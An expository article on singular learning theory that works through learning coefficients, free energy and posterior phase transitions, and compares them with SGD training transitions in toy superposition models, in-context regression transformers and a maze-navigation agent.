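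$$\begin{aligned} Z(n\beta) &\approx c\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda}\int_0^\infty e^{-s}s^{\lambda}\,(\log n\beta - \log s)^{m-1}\,ds \\ &\approx c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda}(\log n\beta)^{m-1}. \end{aligned}$$

The last step drops $\log s$, which stays moderate while $\log n\beta$ grows. The gamma function $\Gamma(\lambda+1)$ is the value of $\int_0^\infty e^{-s}s^\lambda ds$.

Apart from that constant, $Z(n\beta)$ is $V(1/(n\beta))$, the prior volume of the weights whose excess loss is below about $1/(n\beta)$. The same calculation works for any region of weight space, and the ratio of two regions' integrals is the ratio of their probabilities. As $n$ grows, the loss threshold falls, and the region with the smaller $\lambda$ loses volume more slowly. Taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the free energy, in which $\lambda$ is the coefficient of $\log n$. For a regular model,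 this coefficient is $d/2$.

Differentiating $-\log Z$ also gives the average excess loss under the distribution, which is close to $\lambda/(n\beta)$. For a regular model with a million weights, this is $500{,}000/(n\beta)$, so the loss of a typical draw can be well above the minimum. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, fixes a nonzero $w_1$ in the loss $w_1^{2k_1}w_2^{2k_2}$ and lets $w_2$ vary across the line $w_2=0$. The average excess loss is then $1/(2k_2)$ divided by the inverse temperature. This average is the same for every nonzero $w_1$ because the distribution narrows where the valley does, even though the probability varies along the line.

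With real data, the exponent contains $L_n$, which fluctuates around $L$. Watanabe proved that the same $\lambda$ and $m$ govern $\log Z$ on average over datasets. The proof requires the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any other weights to have a variance no larger than a constant times its mean. This condition holds if some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* notes that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for experiments on real data.

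### The two-weight model in full

Let both weights be uniform on the square from −1 to 1, with $K = w_1^2w_2^2$. The signs don't matter, so we can work with $x = |w_1|$ and $y = |w_2|$, both uniform between 0 and 1. The excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $xy \le s$, with $s = \sqrt\varepsilon$. If $x < s$, every $y$ is acceptable. If $x > s$, only values of $y$ up to $s/x$ are. Therefore

$$V(\varepsilon) = s + \int_s^1\frac{s}{x}\,dx = s + s\log\frac1s = \sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

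The exponent is $1/2$ and one logarithm appears, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Levine points out that the exponent stays at $1/2$ instead of rising to $d/2 = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, about 5.6% of the square is acceptable, compared with less than 0.01% for the regular loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

We can see where the logarithm comes from by going along one arm of the cross. Between $w_1 = a$ and $w_1 = b$, the strip of acceptable settings around the line $w_2 = 0$ has half-width $\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1$, and its share of the prior is

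$$\frac14\int_a^b\frac{2\sqrt\varepsilon}{w_1}\,dw_1 = \frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{2}\log\frac ba.$$

This expression contains no $\log\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m=1$ at every point of the two lines except the crossing. The share depends only on the ratio $b/a$, so the stretch from 0.1 to 1 contributes as much as the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1, which is ten times shorter but ten times wider. This pattern continues inward until the strip is about as wide as its distance from the crossing, near $w_1 = \varepsilon^{1/4}$. The number of equal contributions therefore grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Any neighbourhood of the crossing, however small, contains nearly all of them once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so $m=2$ there.

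The partition function follows from the fact that the product $s = xy$ has probability density $-\log s$:

$$Z(n\beta) = \int_0^1(-\log s)\,e^{-n\beta s^2}\,ds \approx \frac{\sqrt\pi}{4\sqrt{n\beta}}\,\bigl(\log n\beta + \gamma + 2\log 2\bigr),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $\gamma + 2\log 2 \approx 1.96$. For the part of the integral inside a central square of half-width $a$, we rescale both weights by $a$. The result is the same expression with $\log(n\beta a^4)$ in place of $\log n\beta$. Subtracting and dividing gives the probability outside the central square,

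$$P_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{4\log(1/a)}{\log n\beta+1.96},$$

which is accurate once $n\beta a^4$ is large.

For $\beta = 1$ and a square of half-width $a = 0.1$, the probability of being outside the square is 58% at a million examples, 50% at about 14 million, 31% at $10^{12}$, and 10% at about $10^{39}$. For $a = 0.01$, it is 62% at $10^{12}$ examples. In the limit of infinite data, all the probability is at the crossing, but no realistic dataset brings the distribution close to that limit.

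The reason is again that ranges of distance spanning the same ratio hold equal probability. With a million examples, the strip is as wide as it is long at a distance of about $n^{-1/4} \approx 0.03$, so the arms span only one and a half factors of ten in distance, and the outermost factor of ten holds over half of the total probability. Extending the arms inward by another factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data.

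Noise in the data moves the best-fitting value of $w_1w_2$ away from zero. This lowers the constant from 1.96 but doesn't change the coefficient of $\log n$. If the noise shifts the best fit by one standard deviation, the constant falls to about 1.11 and the outside probability at a million examples rises from 58% to 62%.

### Regions with different exponents

Concentration is much faster if $\lambda$ itself differs between regions. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* uses a model with one weight, uniform between −2 and 2, and excess loss

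$$K(w) = (w+1)^2(w-1)^4.$$

Both $w=-1$ and $w=1$ are perfect fits. Near −1 the loss is close to $16(w+1)^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$, and near 1 it is close to $4(w-1)^4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Integrating the Boltzmann factor around each minimum gives

$$\frac{\text{probability near } 1}{\text{probability near } {-1}} \approx \frac{2\,\Gamma(5/4)\,(4n\beta)^{-1/4}}{\sqrt{\pi/(16n\beta)}} \approx 2.9\,(n\beta)^{1/4}.$$

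The ratio grows as a power of the number of examples, whereas in the two-weight model it grew only logarithmically. The table compares the two cases for a flat prior.

| $n\beta$ | Two-weight model: probability outside the central square of half-width 0.1 | One-weight model: probability near $w=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 82% | 3.3% |
| $10^6$ | 58% | 1.1% |
| $10^8$ | 45% | 0.34% |
| $10^{12}$ | 31% | 0.035% |

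Probability need not concentrate where two lines of minima cross. If the loss of the two-weight model is changed to $w_1^2w_2^4$, the minima are the same two lines, but now $\lambda = 1/4$ on the line $w_2=0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$ on the rest of the line $w_1=0$. As $n\beta$ grows, the probability moves onto the line $w_2=0$. Integrating across that line gives a density along it proportional to $|w_1|^{-1/2}$, which has a finite integral near zero. The probability within 0.1 of the crossing therefore tends to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%. The crossing has $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m=1$, the same as the other points on the line $w_2=0$.

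Larsson proves a general version of this. For minima with given values of $\lambda$ and $m$, the Boltzmann factor multiplied by $(n\beta)^{\lambda}(\log n\beta)^{1-m}$ converges, away from more singular points, to a fixed distribution of mass over those minima. Where a neighbouring set of minima has the same $\lambda$ but a higher $m$, the density increases towards it like one over the distance, in suitable coordinates, and its integral diverges logarithmically. If the neighbour has a smaller $\lambda$, the integral diverges as a power law. The arms of the original cross are an example of the first case, and the line $w_1=0$ in the modified model, where the density is proportional to $w_2^{-2}$, is an example of the second.

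Singular points do not always change the exponents. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks built from polynomials and the set of functions they can represent. That set can have singular points, for instance where two of its branches meet. If all the weights that produce such a function satisfy a regularity condition, then $m=1$ and $\lambda$ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the network's symmetries. These are the same values as at a typical function. One therefore has to compute the volume before concluding that the distribution favours a singularity.

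### Reducing a general loss to monomials

The examples so far were easy because each loss was, near its minima, a product of powers of single weights. For such a monomial, suppose that the volume element also contains powers of the coordinates:

$$K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi\,dw = b(u)\,|u_1|^{h_1}\cdots|u_d|^{h_d}\,du,$$

with $b$ positive. In one coordinate, integrating $u^{h}$ over the range $u^{2k}\le\varepsilon$ gives a multiple of $\varepsilon^{(h+1)/(2k)}$. With several coordinates, the smallest of these exponents dominates, and each further coordinate that ties with it adds a logarithm:

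$$\lambda = \min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}, \qquad m = \text{the number of coordinates that attain the minimum.}$$

Coordinates with $k_j=0$ do not affect the loss and drop out. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ both ratios are $1/2$, which again gives $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$.

Most losses are not monomials, but Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities shows that any analytic $K \ge 0$ becomes a monomial near every minimum after a change of variables $w = g(u)$, which may consist of several overlapping pieces. Because $g$ is one-to-one away from the minima, volumes can be computed in the new coordinates, and the Jacobian determinant of $g$ supplies the powers $h_j$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio across all the pieces, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together. Since $k_j$ and $h_j$ are whole numbers, $\lambda$ is rational.

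As an example, take $K = w_1^2+w_2^4$ near the origin. The substitution $w_1 = uv^2$, $w_2 = v$ gives

$$K = v^4(1+u^2), \qquad dw_1\,dw_2 = v^2\,du\,dv.$$

The factor $1+u^2$ is positive and does not affect the exponent. For $v$, $2k=4$ and $h=2$, so the ratio is $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$. This substitution covers the settings where $|w_1|$ is at most some multiple of $w_2^2$. Other substitutions cover the remaining settings and give no smaller ratio, so $\lambda = 3/4$. Taking half the number of weights would have given 1, and taking half the number of directions with nonzero curvature would have given $1/2$.

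Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a finite sequence of simple substitutions of this kind, called blow-ups, will succeed. The sequence is not unique, but Watanabe shows that every choice leads to the same $\lambda$ and $m$. He also defines them without any substitution, through the zeta function

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

When extended to negative $z$, the zeta function $\zeta(z)$ has its largest pole at $-\lambda$, and $m$ is the order of that pole. For the two-weight model, $\zeta(z) = \left(\int_0^1x^{2z}dx\right)^2 = 1/(2z+1)^2$, which has a double pole at $-1/2$. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) applies the same method to a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$. If the true mean is zero, $K = \theta^2/2$ and the zeta function has a simple pole at $-1/2$, as expected for a regular model with one parameter.

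There are also shortcuts for losses built from terms in separate weights. If the loss is a sum of such terms, their learning coefficients add. If it is a product, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs, and the multiplicities of any terms tied for smallest add. The sum rule explains why Takio and Suzuki list $\lambda = 3/4$ for a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, even though the mixture has three unknown parameters, the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the mixing proportion $\alpha$. Near the true distribution, the loss depends on the square of the mixture's overall mean and on the square of its extra variance. That variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, so the loss is quartic in $\mu_1-\mu_2$. For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms contribute $1/2$ and $1/4$, and $\alpha$ contributes nothing.

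The algebra is difficult for larger models. Lin wrote in 2010 that software for resolving singularities existed but that his statistical problems were too big for it. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the networks for which mathematicians have found exact values, including deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity, and some three-layer networks. It derives upper bounds for many other three-layer networks. For a typical modern network, researchers must estimate the coefficient by sampling.

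The theory also requires the loss to be analytic. For the smooth but non-analytic function $K = e^{-1/w^2}$, the weights with $K \le \varepsilon$ are those with $|w| \le (\log(1/\varepsilon))^{-1/2}$. This range shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$, so no positive $\lambda$ exists. Networks with ReLU nonlinearities are not analytic in their weights either. Larsson says they would need a separate theory, although *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* credits Aoyagi with exact values for a three-layer ReLU case.

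### The role of the prior

A prior that is positive and bounded near the minima changes the constant $c$ but not $\lambda$ or $m$. A prior that vanishes at a singular point can change $\lambda$ and $m$ too. According to Watanabe, $\lambda < d/2$ if the prior is positive at some minimum where the determinant of the Hessian is zero. With Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, $\lambda \ge d/2$ even in singular models.

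The preference for degenerate weights depends on a prior that gives them enough probability, as the model $f(x) = w^2x$ shows. With a target of zero and inputs of mean square 2, its excess loss is $w^4$, and a flat prior gives $\lambda = 1/4$. The Fisher information is proportional to $w^2$, so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to $|w|$. Under that prior, the volume of weights with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the integral of $|w|$ from 0 to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. This raises the exponent to $1/2$, the value $d/2$ of a regular model with one parameter.

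The edges of the allowed region also affect the exponent. Lin computes it for the function $xy^2$ in two wedges that meet at the origin. The exponent is $1/2$ in the wedge $0\le y\le x$ and $2/3$ in the wedge $0\le x\le y$, because the second wedge excludes the line $y=0$, along which the function is flattest.

### Why the exponent is not curvature

Researchers often call solutions surrounded by many other good ones flat minima, but *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) finds no agreed definition of the term. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it to deep learning, meant a connected region where the loss is nearly constant. Other definitions use the trace of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue, or the logarithm of its determinant. The logarithm also appears in the volume formula for regular models, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* objects that it is undefined for neural networks,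 since the determinant is zero.

Neither curvature nor $\lambda$ determines the other. In the two-weight model, the curvature across the line $w_2=0$ is $2w_1^2$, which varies along the line, while $\lambda$ is $1/2$ throughout. The losses $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but their learning coefficients are $1/4$ and $1/6$.

Curvature also depends on how we write down the weights. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the model's function unchanged, but it moves the minimum at $(1,0)$ to $(10,0)$ and increases the curvature from 2 to 200. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of symmetry in ReLU networks to construct equivalent models with arbitrarily sharp minima. Since these models make identical predictions, their sharpness alone can't explain how well they do on new data. *Fisher-Geometric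 Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) addresses this by measuring sharpness relative to the Fisher matrix, which removes the dependence on coordinates. Any version that inverts that matrix would need to be modified for the two-weight model, whose Fisher matrix isn't invertible at any point.

The learning coefficient avoids the problem because it is an exponent. *The Local Learning Coefficient* gives a short proof. Suppose that a change of variables is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Near a given minimum, the factor by which it stretches volumes then lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and so the new volume $\tilde V$ satisfies

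$$c_1V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2V(\varepsilon).$$

Constant factors change the volume at any fixed tolerance, but they cannot change the power of $\varepsilon$ or of the logarithm, so $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same.

The theorem guarantees that $\lambda$ stays the same under a change of variables only if the inverse is smooth too. For example, substituting $w = v^3$ turns the loss $w^2$ into $v^6$, and a flat prior on $v$ gives $\lambda = 1/6$ instead of $1/2$. The theorem doesn't apply here because the inverse $v = w^{1/3}$ has infinite slope at zero. $\lambda$ changes because a flat prior on $v$ has infinite density in $w$ at the minimum, so it differs from a flat prior on $w$. If we instead convert the flat prior on $w$ into a prior on $v$, its density is proportional to $v^2$, and $\lambda = (2+1)/6 = 1/2$ again.

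The constant $c$ still affects the probabilities for a finite dataset, even though $\lambda$ does not depend on it. If one minimum has excess loss $w^4$ and another has $0.001w^2$, each with ample room around it and the same prior density, their probabilities are proportional to $2\,\Gamma(5/4)(n\beta)^{-1/4}$ and $\sqrt{1000\pi/(n\beta)}$, respectively. The quartic minimum has the smaller learning coefficient, but the shallow quadratic one has more probability until $n\beta$ reaches about 910,000.

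## Free energy and the competition between regions of weight space

The quartic and quadratic minima in the last comparison had the same loss, and only the volumes around them differed. Regions of a real network's weight space usually differ in both. The free energy of a region $U$ combines the two effects in one number. At $\beta = 1$ it is

$$F_n(U) = -\log\int_U \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

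A region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n(U)}$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

### Watanabe's formula

Let $w^*$ minimise the population loss within $U$, and let $\lambda$ and $m$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity there. The volume law makes the integral of $\varphi\,e^{-nK}$ proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Restoring the factor $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ and taking minus the logarithm gives

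$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The last term is random but does not grow with $n$. It contains the prior density near $w^*$, the constant in the volume law and the effect of noise in the data. Watanabe (1999) proved this form for the whole weight space in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*.

The free energy can be split into expected training loss and the posterior's divergence from the prior, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also does. The loss part exceeds $nL_n(w^*)$ only by an amount that stays bounded as $n$ grows, so nearly all of the $\lambda\log n$ term comes from the divergence, which grows as the posterior narrows to a smaller share of the prior.

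Like the volume law, the formula requires an analytic loss and a bounded set of weights. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the prior must be smooth and positive at $w^*$. The proof also needs the variance condition, $E[f] \ge c\,E[f^2]$ for some $c > 0$ and every $w$ in the region, where $f = \log p(y|x,w^*) - \log p(y|x,w)$ is the log-likelihood ratio.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, note that this condition holds in the realisable case, where some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly, and also when the best weights are unique and have a positive definite Fisher matrix. Neither case covers a degenerate region whose lowest loss is above the global minimum, and such a region is often one of the competitors. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their version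 with rewards. Under their assumptions, a corresponding condition holds at global minima, but it has to be verified at other degenerate minima.

The condition fails if equally good weights make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe fit a single S-shaped curve to a target that rises, stays level and then falls symmetrically. One best fit follows the rise and the other follows the fall. Their population losses are equal, but their total losses on $n$ examples differ by order $\sqrt n$, so the posterior concentrates on the one that fits the sample better. Averaged over datasets, the free energy of the whole weight space has an extra term $-\mu\sqrt n$ with $\mu > 0$, which eventually outgrows $\lambda\log n$. The usual formula still holds within a region that contains only one of the two fits.

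### The ratio of two regions

For two regions $A$ and $B$, the logarithm of the probability ratio is the difference of their free energies. Keeping only the two largest terms gives

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = F_n(B) - F_n(A) \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n - n(L_A - L_B),$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lowest losses in each region. Suppose that $A$ has the higher loss and the smaller learning coefficient. The first term then favours $A$ and the second favours $B$. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, $B$ eventually becomes more probable, and the two are equal when

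$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}{L_A - L_B}.$$

Suppose $A$ has loss 0.10 and $\lambda = 5$, and $B$ has loss 0.09 and $\lambda = 20$. The right side is then $15/0.01 = 1500$, so the switch occurs at $n \approx 14{,}400$.

| $n$ | Term favouring $A$: $15\log n$ | Term favouring $B$: $0.01n$ | $A$'s share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 103.6 | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 138.2 | 100 | nearly 100% |
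| 14,000 | 143.2 | 140 | 96% |
| 15,000 | 144.2 | 150 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 148.6 | 200 | nearly 0% |

The same switch happens under tempering: with 100,000 examples, it occurs as $\beta$ rises past about 0.14.

The smaller terms change when the switch happens but don't prevent it. Near the switch, each additional example lowers the log ratio by about 0.009. A prior density 1,000 times higher in $A$ than in $B$ would add $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the log ratio and delay the switch by about 770 examples. A difference of one in the multiplicity changes the log ratio by $\log\log n \approx 2.3$, which shifts the switch by about 250 examples.

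Sampling noise has a larger effect. If $B$ contains the true distribution and the regions' predictions are close, the log-likelihood ratio for one example has a variance of about twice its mean, or 0.02. The sum of these ratios over 14,400 examples has a standard deviation of about 17, which moves the switch by about 1,900 examples in either direction, so the switches for two datasets from the same source can be thousands of examples apart.

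### Why this is a phase transition

At a given pressure, ice and liquid water each have a free energy that depends on temperature, and the phase with the lower free energy is stable. The two curves cross at the melting point, where the energy of the stable phase jumps. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. In the posterior, regions of weight space correspond to the phases, and sample size corresponds to temperature. Watanabe shows that if we divide the weights into $K$ regions, the total free energy is within $\log K$ of the lowest regional free energy. In the example, the total therefore follows $A$'s curve up to the crossing and $B$'s curve after it, and the typical loss of a posterior draw falls from about 0.10 to about 0.09.

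*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the posterior near a crossing as a mixture of two distributions, one for each region. A draw at $n = 14{,}400$ almost always comes from $A$ or $B$ rather than from the weights between them. Watanabe contrasts this with regular models, in which the posterior gradually narrows around a single point as data are added. He counts the jumps between regions among the obstacles to checking that an AI system works as its designer intended, because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

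The sharpness of the transition depends on the difference in $\lambda$. In the example, $A$'s share falls from 90% to 10% between about 14,110 and 14,600 examples. If the learning coefficients differed by 1.5 instead of 15, the switch would come near $n = 1{,}040$, and the same fall would occur between about 780 and 1,300. Transitions in small models can therefore look gradual.

With more than two regions, some may never be the most probable at any $n$. Dividing the two main terms of the free energy by $n$ leaves $L + \lambda(\log n)/n$. If we plot each region as a point with coordinates $\lambda$ and $L$, the regions that minimise this expression are corners of the lower-left boundary of the points' convex hull. A region with $\lambda = 10$ and loss 0.097 lies just above the line from $A$ to $B$, so it is never the most probable. With loss 0.095, it would overtake $A$ near $n = 9{,}100$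 and be overtaken by $B$ near 19,800. Each successive transition lowers the loss by less per unit increase in $\lambda$ than the one before.

### The error of averaged predictions

The free energy formula also gives the error on new data, since each fresh example raises the free energy by the log-loss of the posterior's averaged prediction on it. If the average free energy over datasets follows the formula closely enough for us to subtract consecutive values, the average loss is

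$$L(w^*) + \lambda\bigl(\log(n+1) - \log n\bigr) \approx L(w^*) + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

In the realisable case, no predictor has an average loss below $L(w^*)$. The remaining $\lambda/n$ is then the KL divergence between the true distribution and the averaged prediction, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the Bayesian generalisation error. For a regular model, this error is $d/(2n)$.

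No single network makes this averaged prediction. In a regular, realisable model, one draw from the posterior has an average excess loss of about $d/n$, twice the error of the averaged prediction. The draw is about as far from the posterior's centre as the centre is from the best weights, and averaging removes the first of these errors. A network trained by SGD need not resemble a typical draw. The formula $\lambda/n$ is for $\beta = 1$. At other temperatures, Watanabe's result is $\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\right)$, where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood of the training examples varies across the posterior.

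When equally good weights make different predictions, averaging their predictions can do better than using any single setting of the weights. In Nagayasu and Watanabe's example, the averaged prediction has an expected loss about $\mu/(2\sqrt n)$ below $L(w^*)$. One of the two fits dominates the average on most datasets, but on a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ they are nearly tied, and there the average predicts better than either fit.

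Watanabe also points out that the region with the lowest free energy may not predict best. In the worked example, the expected loss is $0.10 + 5/n$ when averaging over $A$ alone and $0.09 + 20/n$ when averaging over $B$ alone. $B$ predicts better from 1,500 examples on, but the posterior stays in $A$ until about 14,400, because the free energy adds up the losses from predicting each example given the ones before it. $B$'s later gains first have to offset its poor early predictions. At $n = 10{,}000$, the averaged prediction has a loss of about 0.1005, while restricting the posterior to $B$ would give 0.092.

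### A network with two hidden numbers

All of this concerns large $n$, and the formula does not specify how large is large enough. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested it on a network small enough to calculate some of the learning coefficients exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

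$$f(x,w) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Here $W$ is a $2\times 6$ matrix and $b$ contains six biases, so the model has 18 weights. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions.

Each input has its own column of $W$, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the configurations that matter most, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon:

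| Configuration | What the network computes | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Approximates five inputs and outputs zero for the sixth | 7 | 0.06874 |
| $5^+$-gon | The same, with a constant guess of 1/12 for the sixth | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | Approximates all six inputs | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The learning coefficients follow from counting free directions, because the loss is quadratic in the others. Rotating all six arrows together never changes the output, so the 6-gon has one free direction and $\lambda = (18-1)/2 = 8.5$. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow can also have any direction and any sufficiently short length, and the sixth bias can take a range of negative values. These three additional free directions lower $\lambda$ to 7. The $5^+$-gon fixes all three again. Its constant output lowers the expected squared error by $1/144$, or about 0.007.

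The 6-gon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the 5-gon's, and its $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher. Based on these differences alone, the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon would occur at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the standard Gaussian prior, which gives the 6-gon lower density because its weights are larger. This raises the 6-gon's free energy by 2.75 relative to the 5-gon's and moves the predicted switch to $n = 601$. The asymptotic theory neglects this constant, which accounts for about a quarter of the predicted $n$.

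To check the prediction, they sampled the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using ten datasets at each sample size. They classified each draw by the number of corners of the polygon around its arrows and the number of positive biases. Most of the probability moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted value. The formula also implies an earlier switch, near 380 examples, from a square with one positive bias to the 5-gon. The experiment provides little evidence about this earlier switch, because the classification becomes unreliable below about 400 examples. The loss is also not analytic at the squares, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails there.

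### Sample size and training time

In these posterior experiments, $n$ is the number of examples in the likelihood, whereas training time is the number of SGD steps, which can grow without new data. The posterior for a given dataset stays fixed during those steps, and most of its probability may lie beyond a barrier that an SGD run never crosses.

The two processes still differ even if every batch contains new examples, so that the number of examples seen grows with each step. Nearly all the posterior probability can be in $A$ at $n = 14{,}000$ and in $B$ at $n = 15{,}000$, however far apart the regions are, but SGD has to move through weight space to get from one to the other. Even steepest descent on the population loss, which involves no finite sample, can stay near a saddle point for a long time before the loss drops.

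Chen and colleagues trained the same network by SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, making 4,500 passes over the data in each run. They started each run close to a square so that it would pass through high-loss configurations. Fewer than ten of 30 random seeds produced any transition between configurations. In those runs, the loss stayed near the value of one polygon configuration and then fell quickly to the value of another, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose at each drop. Some runs went from one kind of square to another, and others from a square to the 5-gon or on to the $5^+$-gon.

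Since $n$ stayed at 1,000, the posterior did not change during these runs. By the formula, the 6-gon had about 1,700 times the posterior probability of the 5-gon. Yet SGD never made the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the clearest one in the posterior. The authors suggest that this transition may be possible during training but very improbable at any one step.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition between two configurations during training has a Bayesian antecedent. This is a sample size at which the posterior's preference between the two switches from the first to the second. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training, as the missing transition to the 6-gon shows. Ignoring constant terms, a transition that lowers the loss has an antecedent exactly when it raises $\lambda$. Their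 free energy curves suggest antecedents for all the observed transitions except possibly two between kinds of square, where the analysis was inconclusive.

The hypothesis requires only that two configurations change places in the ranking, even if a third holds nearly all the probability. With the values above, the 5-gon and the $5^+$-gon change places near $n = 1{,}590$, where the 6-gon is over a hundred million times as probable as either. Someone sampling from the posterior would never notice the switch, although SGD does make the corresponding move. The hypothesis doesn't predict when a training run will make a transition, because it gives no way to convert sample size to training steps.

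### Tests on larger networks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a richer test on transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, they trained transformers with 2.65 million weights to continue sequences of pairs $(x, y)$. In each sequence, $y = t^{\top}x$ plus noise, where $t$ is a hidden vector of eight numbers drawn from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. A network can do well by learning these vectors and working out from the earlier pairs which one is in use. It can instead use ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, which also works for vectors outside the set.

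The specialised solution, which learns the set of $M$ vectors, always has lower loss on the training distribution than ridge regression, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows. Carroll and colleagues expected its $\lambda$ to grow with $M$, since it has more vectors to store. The formula then suggests three outcomes. With few vectors, the specialised solution has both lower loss and lower $\lambda$, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, training should reach ridge regression first and move to the specialised solution later. With many, training should reach ridge regression and stay there for a very long time.

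The runs matched this pattern. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the error on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. From $M = 362$ upwards, the networks ended near ridge regression. The estimated $\lambda$ of the specialised networks rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression around the $M$ where this detour first appeared.

Two results did not match the theory. The estimated $\lambda$ of the specialised networks stopped rising above $M = 32$, perhaps because the networks only approximated the ideal solution. For any finite $M$, the posterior must also eventually move to the specialised solution, but the networks with large $M$ showed no sign of leaving ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to too little training, too small a network or a real difference between SGD and the posterior. They also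 had to assume that the lower-order terms cancel, which the toy model suggests is risky at small $n$.

Elliott and colleagues tested the trade-off in reinforcement learning, using regret instead of log-loss. They trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an $11\times 11$ grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner especially often. The network first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimated $\lambda$ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across the three phases, while the regret fell. If training stops in the second phase, the mouse heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues argue that a simpler policy with an unintended goal can be more probable than the best policy until there is enough data.

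The result confirms that $\lambda$ rises as regret falls, but many accounts of learning predict this. Theories of deep linear networks, for example, describe training as a series of steps towards lower loss and greater complexity without referring to a posterior. A stricter test would compare the time of a transition with the sample size that the formula gives. Elliott and colleagues say that there is still no precise description of how the two processes are related.

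Some training stages do not fit the trade-off. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated $\lambda$ of a small language model and of a transformer for in-context regression. In both models, the estimate rose during some stages and fell during others. In the regression transformer, it fell over two long stages while predictions on typical sequences kept improving. Many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero during these stages, which made the output insensitive to other weights and may explain part of the fall.

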